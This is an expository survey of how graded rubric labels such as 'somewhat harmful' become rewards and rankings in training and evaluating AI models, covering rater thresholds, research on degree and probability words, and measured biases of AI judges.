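# Disagreement over Graded Rubric Words such as "Somewhat Harmful" in Training and Evaluating AI Models

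## How a graded word becomes a reward or a ranking

A graded label is a word or number from an ordered set that a rater gives to an AI model's output, such as "somewhat harmful" or a 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers of language models collect these labels in large numbers because no simple program can compute how harmful or helpful a reply is. They use the labels to train models to give well-rated kinds of reply more often, and to evaluate models by ranking them or checking whether one is safe enough to release.

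The rater may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that applies a rubric (the written criteria and the names of the levels) to an output. AI judges are much cheaper. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more and that of an AI judgment at under a cent. With either kind of rater, two who read the same reply with equal care can choose different words for it, because "somewhat" and "very" have a clear order but no fixed boundaries. The effect of this disagreement depends on how the label is used.

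### On the rater's screen

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and Dix asked annotators to grade replies to 726 prompts. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had written the prompts to provoke harmful output. The choices were "not at all harmful", "mildly harmful", "moderately harmful", "very harmful" and "extremely harmful", each with a line of explanation. For example, "moderately harmful" meant noticeable harm that people could manage with some effort. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), four annotators graded safety from 0 to 5, where higher numbers meant safer replies and 2 meant "Somewhat Unsafe".

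An AI judge may get much less guidance. The judge prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) labels 1 as "completely harmless" and 10 as "extremely harmful" but doesn't label the eight levels between them. A pattern-matching step then extracts the number from the judge's answer, and that number becomes the reward label.

### From label to reward

Training requires scores for outputs that no rater has seen. A reward model provides them by learning from human or AI judgments how to score any output. Developers usually train it on pairs of outputs in which the better one is marked, and they can create these pairs from ratings. In one recipe that Lambert describes, the developer pairs the highest-rated reply to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, then labels the first "chosen" and the second "rejected".

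The usual way to fit scores to such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every output has a hidden strength, here its reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring output *i* to output *j* is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a chance of about 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a chance of about 0.95. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these chances, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Converting grades into pairs loses most of the grading information, because "not harmful" against "extremely harmful" makes the same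 kind of pair as "somewhat harmful" against "very harmful". Some developers have tried loss functions that keep the size of the gap between grades, but the common practice is to discard it.

Others use the AI judge's rating directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model this way on medical and science questions. The model wrote sixteen replies to each prompt. A judge read each reply alongside a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria specific to that prompt and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. In a variant, the judge answered yes or no on each criterion, and the reward was the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. These weights also came from graded words, to which the team assigned numbers by hand,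 with 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important" and 0.3 for "Optional". The single overall rating generally gave better results, and the researchers found fixed weights brittle.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained models with five different judges, keeping the rubrics and the starting model the same. The starting model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Training with the best judge therefore produced about twice the gain of training with the worst.

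Unless that spread came from chance variation between training runs, the judges must have differed in how they ranked replies, how finely they separated them, or how steadily they scored. Plain harshness is a poor explanation because the training method compares each reply with the other replies to the same prompt, subtracting their average reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If a judge marked every reply two points lower, the training updates would be the same, as long as no rating hit the bottom of the scale. Reply length may be one clue to how the judges differed. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, 97% of replies from the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge hit a 4,000-character limit, compared with 16% from the model trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge.

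### From label to ranking

Evaluators reduce the same labels to one figure per system, either by averaging them or by counting how many reach a cutoff. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared sixteen models using *Bloom*, a tool that tests models for unwanted behaviour. An AI judge scored conversations from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared, and each model's "elicitation rate" was the share of its conversations that scored 7 or more. This rate treats a 7 the same as a 10, and a 6 the same as a 1. The tool can also report the average score, which keeps those differences but assumes that equal steps in score represent equal differences in behaviour.

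Ford and colleagues analyzed 82,256 human ratings of eight models in two ways. They reported an attack success rate, meant to show whether a model produced any harmful content on a prompt. They also fitted a statistical model that uses only the order of the five labels and estimates how harsh each annotator tends to be. Adjusting for harshness matters here because seventeen annotators rated the four older models and twelve rated their successors, so a stricter second panel could make the newer models look more harmful. A stricter panel alone can't explain all the results, because it would have raised the attack success rate for all four model families, and the rate rose for GPT and Claude but fell for Pixtral and Qwen.

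### Order without spacing

Words such as "not", "somewhat", "very" and "extremely" form an ordinal scale, which means they have an order but no defined spacing. The step from "not" to "somewhat" may not be as large as the step from "very" to "extremely". Anyone who averages ratings on this scale has to choose the spacing by assigning a number to each word.

The numbers assigned to graded labels can decide which model ranks higher. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an AI judge labels whether a response shows a target behaviour, and each label has a numerical value: 1.0 for a strong match, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.2 for a weak or ambiguous one and 0.0 for none. A model's score is the mean of these values. Suppose one model gets a partial match and a "no match", for a mean of 0.25, and another gets two weak matches, for a mean of 0.2. The first model ranks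 higher. If a weak match were worth 0.3, the second would rank higher with the same labels.

Middle labels are especially hard to apply consistently. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose developers first had judges mark each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. AI judges agreed less on "partially satisfied", both with one another and with human experts, and the developers reduced the reward to two values. Lower agreement would be expected because "partially" can be confused with the label on either side, while each end label has only one neighbor. With two values, however, a nearly complete answer can earn the same reward as a failed one.

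### Where each rater draws the line

The threshold model explains much of this behaviour. In this model, each rater judges how severe an output is and chooses a label using personal thresholds. Suppose harm severity runs from 0 to 10, and the labels are not (0), somewhat (1), very (2) and extremely harmful (3). Rater A starts using "somewhat" at severity 2, "very" at 5 and "extremely" at 8. Rater B starts using them at 4, 7 and 9. Both read the same four outputs.

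| Harm severity of the output | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (not) | 0 (not) |
| 3 | 1 (somewhat) | 0 (not) |
| 6 | 2 (very) | 1 (somewhat) |
| 8.5 | 3 (extremely) | 2 (very) |

A and B agree on one label in four, but they never rank two outputs in opposite orders. The biggest difference in their rankings is that B gives the same label to the outputs of severity 1 and 3, which A labels differently.

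Whether this disagreement causes problems depends on how the labels are used. If the four outputs came from one system, A's labels would give it an average harm of 1.5, with 75% of outputs "somewhat harmful" or worse, while B's would give 0.75 and 50%. Comparisons between outputs are affected much less. A's labels order all six pairs, and B's order five of them in the same direction. But a developer who pairs outputs labeled by different raters can get the order wrong. If A rates an output of severity 5.5 and B rates one of severity 6.5, A labels the milder output "very harmful" and B labels the worse one "somewhat harmful".

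If both raters grade every output, however, their different thresholds are of some use. The averages of their two labels are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which separate all four outputs, while B's labels alone do not.

A is stricter than B, but not by a constant amount, since their thresholds lie 2, 2 and 1 points apart. Ford and colleagues' adjustment gives each annotator a single shift along the whole scale, which would fit A and B fairly well. It would fit badly for a rater who rarely uses the middle of the scale, a habit that Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) warn about in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*.

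Mishra and colleagues' own account of rating is looser and probably more realistic. Each rater perceives an output's severity in their own way, and the chance that they give a certain label or a higher one never falls as perceived severity rises. Thresholds become zones in which the rater could give either label. The account also doesn't assume that all raters share one inner scale, so the example of A and B, who differ only in where they set their thresholds, doesn't fully illustrate it.

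### Why two labels differ

A and B differ in their thresholds. One calls the output of severity 6 "very harmful" and the other calls it "somewhat harmful", although both would rank it between the same two outputs. A developer can define where each word begins with anchors (descriptions or worked examples of a level), or correct for each rater's strictness afterwards. A developer who needs only the order can also keep each rater's comparisons and ignore the words.

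None of this helps when raters use the same word to judge different things, which is a criterion difference. The judge prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) defines its harm scale, from 1 to 5, by "how much the response advances the harmful objective". Ford and colleagues' scale measures consequences, up to severe and possibly irreversible harm. A complete, working guide to dodging train fares would score higher than a partial recipe for a poison on the first scale, because it fully serves its user's purpose, but far lower on the second.

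Changing raters' thresholds never reverses the order in which they rank items, so no anchor for "somewhat" can reconcile raters who have these two ideas of harm in mind. Someone has to decide which idea the word refers to, or give each its own scale. Statistical correction can make the problem worse, because a model that forces all raters onto one scale treats a real difference in perception as what Mishra and colleagues call "misfit or residual error". A plain agreement statistic cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, because it can be equally low for both.

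A rater is unstable when it gives different labels to the same output, or to an equivalent one. Gupta and colleagues had AI judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, and varied more without extended reasoning. Better wording may narrow the range of doubt around a threshold, but the direct remedies are to average repeated scores or pick a steadier judge. Repeated scoring doesn't resolve disagreements over thresholds or criteria, since rater A, for example, would label the output of severity 6 "very harmful" every time.

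## What people mean by "somewhat harmful"

The threshold model doesn't specify how far apart people's thresholds usually are. Psychologists have studied a closely related question since the 1950s by putting numbers on degree words such as "very" and probability words such as "likely". The studies below don't involve harm ratings, so rubric writers can learn more from them about "somewhat" than about "harmful".

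### Numbers for degree and probability words

Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some adverbs act as multipliers. On this hypothesis an adjective has a psychological value, which is its position on a mental scale, and the adverb multiplies that value by a fixed number *m*:

$$\text{value of "very harmful"} = m_{\text{very}} \times \text{value of "harmful"}$$

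Cliff tested the rule using Mosier's data on several suitable phrases, and the results supported it. He returned to the idea in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (Cliff, 1959), published in *Psychological Review*.

If the rule holds for "harmful", raters can agree completely about the adverbs and still disagree about the labels, because they assign different severities to "harmful" itself. Suppose "somewhat" multiplies the severity by 0.5 and "very" multiplies it by 1.5. If one rater puts "harmful" at 4 out of 10, "somewhat harmful" is 2 and "very harmful" is 6. If another puts it at 6, the two phrases are 3 and 9. The raters differ by 1 point on "somewhat harmful" and by 3 points on "very harmful".

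Probability words are easier to study because everyone can answer in percentages. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average percentages that people in 20 studies gave for 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the instructions and contexts differed. "Possible" was an exception, with distinctly different meanings for different people. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

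However, two groups can have the same average interpretation of a word even when individuals disagree about it. A group in which half the people read "likely" as 60% and half as 80% has the same average as a group in which everyone reads it as 70%. Anyone who gives a rubric to individual raters needs to know how much interpretations vary from person to person.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, measured that spread by showing 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the report's authors meant. The best estimates had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 13 percentage points for "likely" and "very likely", and 21 points for "unlikely" and "very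 unlikely".

US intelligence agencies have an official range for each phrase, such as 55% to 80% for "likely". Participants who didn't see these ranges put their best estimate inside the official range for the phrase 59% of the time. Their full ranges, from lowest to highest estimate, overlapped with the official ones by only 32% on average. When the researchers printed the official range in brackets after the phrase, the two figures rose to 82% and 66%. A link to a table of ranges helped much less, and fewer than half of those who had it clicked on it.

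The subject matter may also affect how people interpret these words. Participants in this study took "likely" to mean 73% on average. Wintle and colleagues compare this with an earlier study that used sentences from the UN climate panel's reports, where the average was 54%. The official definitions also differed between the two studies, so the subject may not be the only cause.

These differences between people look more like personal thresholds than carelessness. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* estimated how well each word described different probabilities for each participant. Individual differences were "large but stable", and the estimates predicted participants' judgments in a separate task, which would not happen if the differences were random slips.

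### Agreement on order

A common summary of this research is that people agree more on the order of degree words than on how much each word means. This fits individuals better than group averages, since Mosteller and Youtz found that whole groups also agreed fairly well on how much each word means. In Wintle and colleagues' study, the average estimates were 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely", so few people's "unlikely" would be higher than someone else's "likely". But with a standard deviation of 21 points, two people could easily differ by 20 points on "unlikely" alone.

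The agreement on order is less informative than it seems, because anyone who speaks English knows that "very likely" means more than "likely". Two raters can both place "very harmful" above "somewhat harmful" and still disagree about whether a racist joke or a guide to shoplifting deserves the higher label. The threshold model only works if raters put the outputs themselves in the same order, and studies of words alone can't show that they do.

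### Harmful to whom, and compared with what

"Harmful" has no scale like the one from 0% to 100% that probability words share. It is a gradable adjective, like "tall", which means that things can be more or less harmful. A tall six-year-old is shorter than a short adult, so anyone who uses "tall" needs a comparison class, a group to judge against.

Even the meaning of words for plain quantities depends on what people are counting. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) asked 203 people how accurately sentences such as "There are a lot of apples in the image" described pictures of 2 to 100 objects. The number of objects had the strongest effect on the ratings. But people also found "many" a slightly better description, and "few" a slightly worse one, for kinds of objects that are large in real life.

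To apply "harmful", raters also have to decide which kind of harm counts. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models treat disability, had raters grade prompts separately for "time to respond", legal consequence and harm to the person. The grades are separate because dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequence, while denying someone the right to vote may put nobody in immediate physical danger. A rater with a single harm scale has to weigh these against each other, and two raters may weigh them differently.

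The result also depends on what raters compare an output with. For its Helpful and Harmless dataset, the AI company Anthropic did not define harm, but asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies from a model and pick the more harmful of two. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the data and found that some crowdworkers had tried to do this by asking about alphabet soup and others by asking about violent crime. It also labeled about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. In 43.7% of them, the reply was harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer. A developer who treats "less harmful" as "harmless" would be wrong about a large part of this dataset.

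The clearest evidence on "harmful to whom" comes from *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024). The study recruited 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw 50 of about 1,000 AI-generated images, along with their prompts, and rated from 0 to 4 both how harmful or offensive they found each image and how harmful or offensive they thought other people would find it.

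| | Harmful to you | Harmful to others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

The average was also higher for "others" in all three age groups and all five ethnic groups. Differences in strictness between raters can't explain the increase, because the same people rated the same images on the same scale. They most likely answered a different question. "Other people" include some who are more easily offended than the rater, and a rater who thinks of them will choose a higher number. The change in wording also shrank the gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.09.

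If a rubric's only question is "how harmful is this?", each rater has to decide whether to answer for themselves or for other people. Those who consider other people will look stricter than those who answer for themselves, even if both groups use the same threshold for each rating. Some comments in the study suggest that raters do consider other people. One rater wrote that an image "could be seen as violent/graphic content to some people".

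### Four raters, nearly the same ranking

In *DisaBench*, four raters with personal experience of disability each graded 175 prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the test's categories of harm almost identically, with a Spearman's rho of 0.99 (1 means the rankings are the same). If that figure covers all twelve categories, it allows only one or two swaps between neighboring categories.

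Differences in strictness would explain both results. Random error is a poor explanation for the medians, because a rater's upward and downward errors should largely cancel out over 175 prompts. The near-perfect rank correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares averages over categories of 10 to 32 prompts, which hide disagreements about single prompts. Krippendorff's alpha for single prompts was 0.632, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own disability experience. This is hard to reconcile with a rho of 0.99 unless the effect on the ranking was very small.

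Raters agreed less when they judged model replies instead of prompts and had to choose between "harmful" and "safe". Two raters labeled each of 525 replies and disagreed on 143 (27%). Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.31. It was as low as 0.09 for replies that might pity or glorify disability, and was 0.18 for replies that might ignore a disability where it mattered. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping.

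If the raters differed only in their thresholds, they would split over borderline replies in every category. Kim and colleagues attribute the uneven disagreement to real disputes among disabled people about what counts as harm, which would mean the raters applied different criteria. They argue that vague guidelines were not the cause, because the same rubric worked well for the clear-cut categories. But the contested categories may also contain more borderline replies, so different thresholds could explain some of the pattern.

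### One level apart

When the raters in Ford and colleagues' study of eight multimodal models disagreed, they were usually one level apart. The most common split was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and a reply almost never received both the lowest and highest labels. The researchers take this as a sign that the raters had no "fundamental interpretive differences".

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, also found that most disagreements were between neighboring levels, this time on harder prompts. They relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labeled safe or harmful, choosing those that were hardest for a group of trained classifiers to classify. Six students used the levels "Completely Safe", "Uncertain Safe", "Uncertain Harmful" and "Completely Harmful". At least two students labeled each of 225 prompts, which gave 945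 pairs of labels to compare.

Disagreements of one level are consistent with raters setting different thresholds, but they would be common on a short scale anyway. A four-level scale has six possible pairs of different labels, and three of those pairs are one level apart. Raters who chose labels at random would therefore be one level apart in half of their disagreements. With five levels, the share would be 40%.

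Ford and colleagues' raters clearly weren't choosing at random. About 67% of their ratings were "not at all harmful" and 9% were "extremely harmful". If raters had picked labels at random in the observed proportions, more than a fifth of their disagreements would have been between these two labels, but almost none were.

A more realistic kind of random error does fit the data. Suppose two raters both use "somewhat" from severity 2, "very" from 5 and "extremely" from 8, and each misjudges severity by up to 1 point. An output of severity 4.8 might seem like 4.3 to one and 5.5 to the other, so they label it "somewhat harmful" and "very harmful". Although their thresholds are identical, they can disagree by one level, but never by two, because that would take a difference of at least 3 points and their errors allow at most 2. Raters who use different criteria can produce the same pattern if the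 two criteria usually go together, as the amount of detail in a dangerous answer and the damage it could cause often do.

The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If two raters differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one gives the higher label whenever they disagree, while random errors go both ways. In the WildGuardMix study, the students changed the original labels from safe to harmful for 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%. If the students had only been stricter than the original labelers, nearly all the changes would have gone one way, so a good part of the disagreement must come from error or different criteria. The share of changed labels is probably higher than for ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose hard ones. Asking the same people to rate the same items again would help separate error from the other causes.

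Raters may apply different criteria partly because of the names of the levels. The linguist Nouwen explains that adverbs such as "completely" go only with adjectives whose scale has a maximum, such as "straight". Harm has no obvious maximum, so "completely harmful" has no clear meaning as an amount of harm. Raters could easily take it to mean "definitely harmful", especially next to levels that contain the word "uncertain". The researchers wanted the scale to capture uncertainty, but they left the two middle levels undefined. One of their examples of a "Completely Harmful" prompt is a request for an insult for someone with a hairy back. That rating makes sense if the label expresses certainty, but a rater who took it to mean the worst kind of harm would choose a lower level.

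### When the boundary separates safe from unsafe

One-level disagreements matter most when they cross the boundary between safe and unsafe. Ferrao and colleagues merged their four levels into "safe" and "harmful", partly because disagreements seemed to fall between neighboring levels "rather than across the safe/harmful boundary". But "Uncertain Safe" and "Uncertain Harmful" are neighboring levels on opposite sides of that boundary. After the merger, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, which means that the students still disagreed in more than a fifth of the pairs if the two labels were about equally common.

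Such disputes can change a headline figure considerably. Kim and colleagues gave the 143 disputed replies in *DisaBench* to a fifth rater, who called 57 of them harmful, bringing the overall share of harmful replies to 23.6%. The share would have been about 13% if they had counted every disputed reply as safe, and 40% if they had counted every one as harmful. The fifth rater was an experienced red teamer with no personal experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category.

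Moving the cutoff can reverse a trend. Ford and colleagues' attack success rates closely match the share of ratings at "mildly harmful" or above, so their cutoff lies where raters disagreed most often. Readers can use the published counts to recalculate the rates with the cutoff one level higher.

| Older and newer model | "Mildly harmful" or worse | "Moderately harmful" or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% |
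| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% |

Three of the four trends have the same direction at both cutoffs. But GPT-5 looks less safe than GPT-4o at the lower cutoff and slightly safer at the higher one. The reversal comes from the label "mildly harmful", which made up 4% of GPT-4o's ratings and 14% of GPT-5's.

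Part of that increase may reflect a real change in the models. Raters labeled the reply a default refusal, meaning the model declined to answer, in 63% of ratings for GPT-4o but fewer than 1% for GPT-5. A reply that engages with a hostile prompt gives raters more to object to than a refusal does. But the second panel may also have had a lower threshold for "mildly harmful", and the counts alone can't separate these two explanations.

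## How AI judges read graded words

An AI judge can give the same output the same label every time and still use a term such as "somewhat harmful" differently from the people it replaces. A developer who replaces two panels of people with one judge no longer has to ask whether the second panel was stricter than the first, but may mistake the judge's consistent labels for measurements.

### Ten words, five numbers

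The simplest way to find out how a model interprets a word is to have it turn the word into a number. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the share of time for that task. Only the degree word changed between instructions. Tabach tested ten words, ran each prompt 30 times, and repeated the experiment at two settings for output randomness. A second set of prompts also stated the current share. The total was 6,620 runs, including a few controls.

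Without a stated starting share, and with randomness at its minimum, the model gave only five different median answers for the ten words. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50 in every run, and the five strongest words gave between 0.60 and 0.70. The answers mostly rose in the order that Tabach expected, with a Spearman's rho of 0.845. The exception was "moderately", whose median of 0.45 was lower than that of "slightly", perhaps because the model treated the word as advice to keep things moderate. More randomness spread the answers out but didn't separate the four weak words into a clear scale.

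When the prompt stated the current share, that number usually mattered more than the word. Grouping the answers by starting share accounted for 78% of the variation in their rank order, and grouping them by word accounted for 8%. These averages hide a reversal:

| Starting share | Variation that the word accounts for | Variation that the starting share accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 65% | 13% |
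| 32% to 75% | 7% | 88% |

When the starting share was 75%, each of the ten words gave a median of 80%. When it was 89%, the model made small increases for the weak words. It made no change for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly" in any of the 30 runs, usually with the explanation that the shares had to add up to 100%. It also made no change for "dramatically" in 29 runs. "Drastically" nearly always produced an increase, to a median of 91%.

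Some dependence on the starting point is sensible, since 89% can't increase by much. People also interpret degree words relative to context, as they do with "tall". Tabach didn't give people the same task, so the experiment can't show whether they would distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" any better. It also didn't include an instruction without a degree word. This model may therefore answer 0.50 to any request to increase something, in which case the weak words had no effect.

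The task also differs from grading because Tabach's model gave a number for a word, while a judge chooses a word for an output. A judge also normally sees all the levels of the scale in order, so it can use the list to place "mildly harmful" below "moderately harmful" even if it would rank the words differently on their own. The results come from one small model and do not directly concern harm, but they give a rubric writer reason to doubt that a model will distinguish "slightly harmful" from "somewhat harmful" when the adverb is the only difference.

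### Reversing the scale

Most rubrics attach a number to each word, and a judge could respond to the number more than to the word. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separated the two by reversing the numbers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the test works like this:

1. The judge scores each output with the ordinary rubric, where 1 is very poor and 5 is excellent.
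2. It scores the same outputs with the same criteria but the numbers swapped, so that 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor.
3. The researchers subtract each of these reversed scores from 6, which puts them back on the ordinary scale.
4. The judge scores the outputs once more with the ordinary rubric, to show how often it agrees with itself when nothing has changed.

A judge that finds a summary excellent should give it 5 and then 1, and 6 − 1 is 5 again. A judge that is drawn to high numbers might give it 5 both times, and the second score would convert to 1. The measure of the effect is

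$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of outputs that get the same score in both ordinary runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that get the same score in the first ordinary run and the converted reversed run. Without the subtraction, an unsteady judge would appear to be confused by the reversal when it had merely changed its mind.

Two judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, show why this matters.

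| Judge | Agreement between ordinary runs | Agreement after reversal | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally good after the rubric's numbers are reversed. But Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the rubric stays the same, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the swapped numbers. GPT-5.4 follows the words better but repeats its scores less often, so a developer who chose between them by running each one twice on the same rubric would pick Gemma.

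Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 30 of the 35 combinations, Δ was above 0.02, the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect, and it was never negative. Larger models weren't reliably better. The Qwen3.5 judge with 122 billion parameters had a larger Δ than the one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

The effect also varied with what the judge had to assess. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest Δ on coherence or relevance, and most had their smallest on consistency (whether the source text supports the summary). The researchers hypothesize that this is because a judge can check consistency against the source but has to form its own standard of coherence. That doesn't explain every result. On BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with a separate rubric for each task, safety was the second most affected capability although its criteria were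 fairly explicit. This is discouraging because, of all these results, it is the closest to harm grading.

A judge that gives middling scores will pass the test whether or not it follows the words, because a score of 3 on a five-point scale converts to 3. The test's scale is also unusual, since most people and most training text treat a higher number as better, so a human rater might sometimes slip too. No people took the test, so Δ shows that the numbers influence these judges, but not that they influence them more than they would a person.

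### What reversal does to rankings

Errors on single outputs can cancel when an evaluator averages them, so a judge could fail the reversal test and still rank systems correctly. Kim and colleagues checked this by ranking the systems from the ordinary scores and again from the converted reversed scores. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of systems is in the same order and −1 when every pair is in the opposite order.

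On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven judges produced identical rankings in both directions. Tau was 0.667 for gpt-oss-120B and only 0.286 for GPT-4o-mini, which means that about 64% of pairs kept their order if there were no ties. Both of these judges also ranked a different system first after the reversal. On SummEval, every judge's ranking changed, but tau ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, higher than for either of those two judges on BiGGen-Bench. Some of these changes would have happened without the reversal, because judges also vary between identical runs.

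An evaluator who doesn't want the ranking to depend on the direction of the scale can score everything with the scale in each direction and average the results. This slightly raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases on the two benchmarks that have such ratings. On three other benchmarks, where the judge's scores decide which of two answers is better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases.

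Most of that improvement probably doesn't come from mixing the directions. Averaging any two runs removes some random error and breaks some ties, so the fair comparison is with two runs in the same direction. The researchers made this comparison for four judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average didn't clearly beat both two ordinary runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. On RewardBench, for example, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two ordinary runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed runs. Gemma seems to have judged these answers better with the reversed scale, and mixing the two directions gave it part of that benefit.

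Averaging the two directions therefore removes an arbitrary choice but requires a second run. It doesn't make the judge read the words correctly, and the bias would cancel only if it were equally large in each direction, which is not guaranteed.

### Predicting the verdict without the reply

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) could often predict an AI judge's verdict from the rubric alone, although the verdict should also depend on the reply. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judge whether replies to HealthBench's medical conversations met each criterion. They then trained a text classifier to predict these pass or fail verdicts from the criterion's wording, without the conversation or the reply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on failures, was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies,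 compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a separate test, rubrics for research questions also predicted verdicts better than chance.

The prediction result shows that a criterion's wording carries information about the verdict, but not that the judge ignored the reply. Some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most replies from a weak model will fail a criterion that demands a particular drug at the correct starting dose, so even a perfect judge's verdicts on it would be easy to predict.

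Two further experiments are harder to explain away. In the first, the researchers had another model write pairs of replies, one that met a criterion and one that violated it. The judge passed the good reply and failed the bad one in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both replies the same verdict in 44% of pairs, and in 18% it failed the good reply and passed the bad one. In the second experiment, the researchers kept the reply the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The judge's verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of replies from one model and 32.2% of replies from another.

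Some of the unchanged verdicts in the second experiment could be correct. For example, a reply that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". This explanation doesn't apply to the first experiment, although some of the generated replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. The judge was also a small, old model, and it gave pass or fail verdicts rather than graded labels. A developer can easily run the same check on a stronger judge by writing a few pairs of replies that clearly belong on different levels and seeing whether the judge labels them differently.

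### Levels that allow no exceptions

An AI judge that follows a rubric's wording can still disagree with people, because people don't always follow it. The top level of a scale often has an absolute description, such as "entirely accurate". A judge that reads this literally can't give the top level to a response that contains even one false statement.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares human labels with those of three language models and of Jev, a cheaper kind of AI judge that returns a probability for each permitted label without an explanation. One dataset contains answers to everyday questions, graded for factuality. Human raters put 50 of 120 answers at the top level, "Entirely accurate". Jev scored 118 of the answers and put only 12 at that level.

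In two cases that the researchers examined closely, two of the three human raters chose "Entirely accurate" and the third chose "Mostly accurate". Jev and all three language models chose "Partially accurate", two levels below the top. In each case, the language models gave the same reason, a factual error in the answer. One answer said that LED televisions create their images with light-emitting diodes, but the diodes only light a liquid-crystal screen from behind. The other said that an SD card needs no power supply.

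Here the judges applied the rubric more faithfully than the raters did. The AI labels are better if the developer wants to find answers without errors, but they are wrong in a consistent direction if the developer wants to predict what people would say. Random mistakes by the human raters don't explain the gap well, because Jev matched the human label less often when all three raters agreed (17% of 23 answers) than when they were split (46% of 95).

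The same disagreement can arise over harm scales with an absolute level. If 1 means "completely harmless", a literal judge may not give a 1 to a recipe that involves a sharp knife, while a person would give it to anything unobjectionable. But AI judges don't always read graded words strictly. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, put 70 of 117 answers at the top factuality level and was more generous than the human raters.

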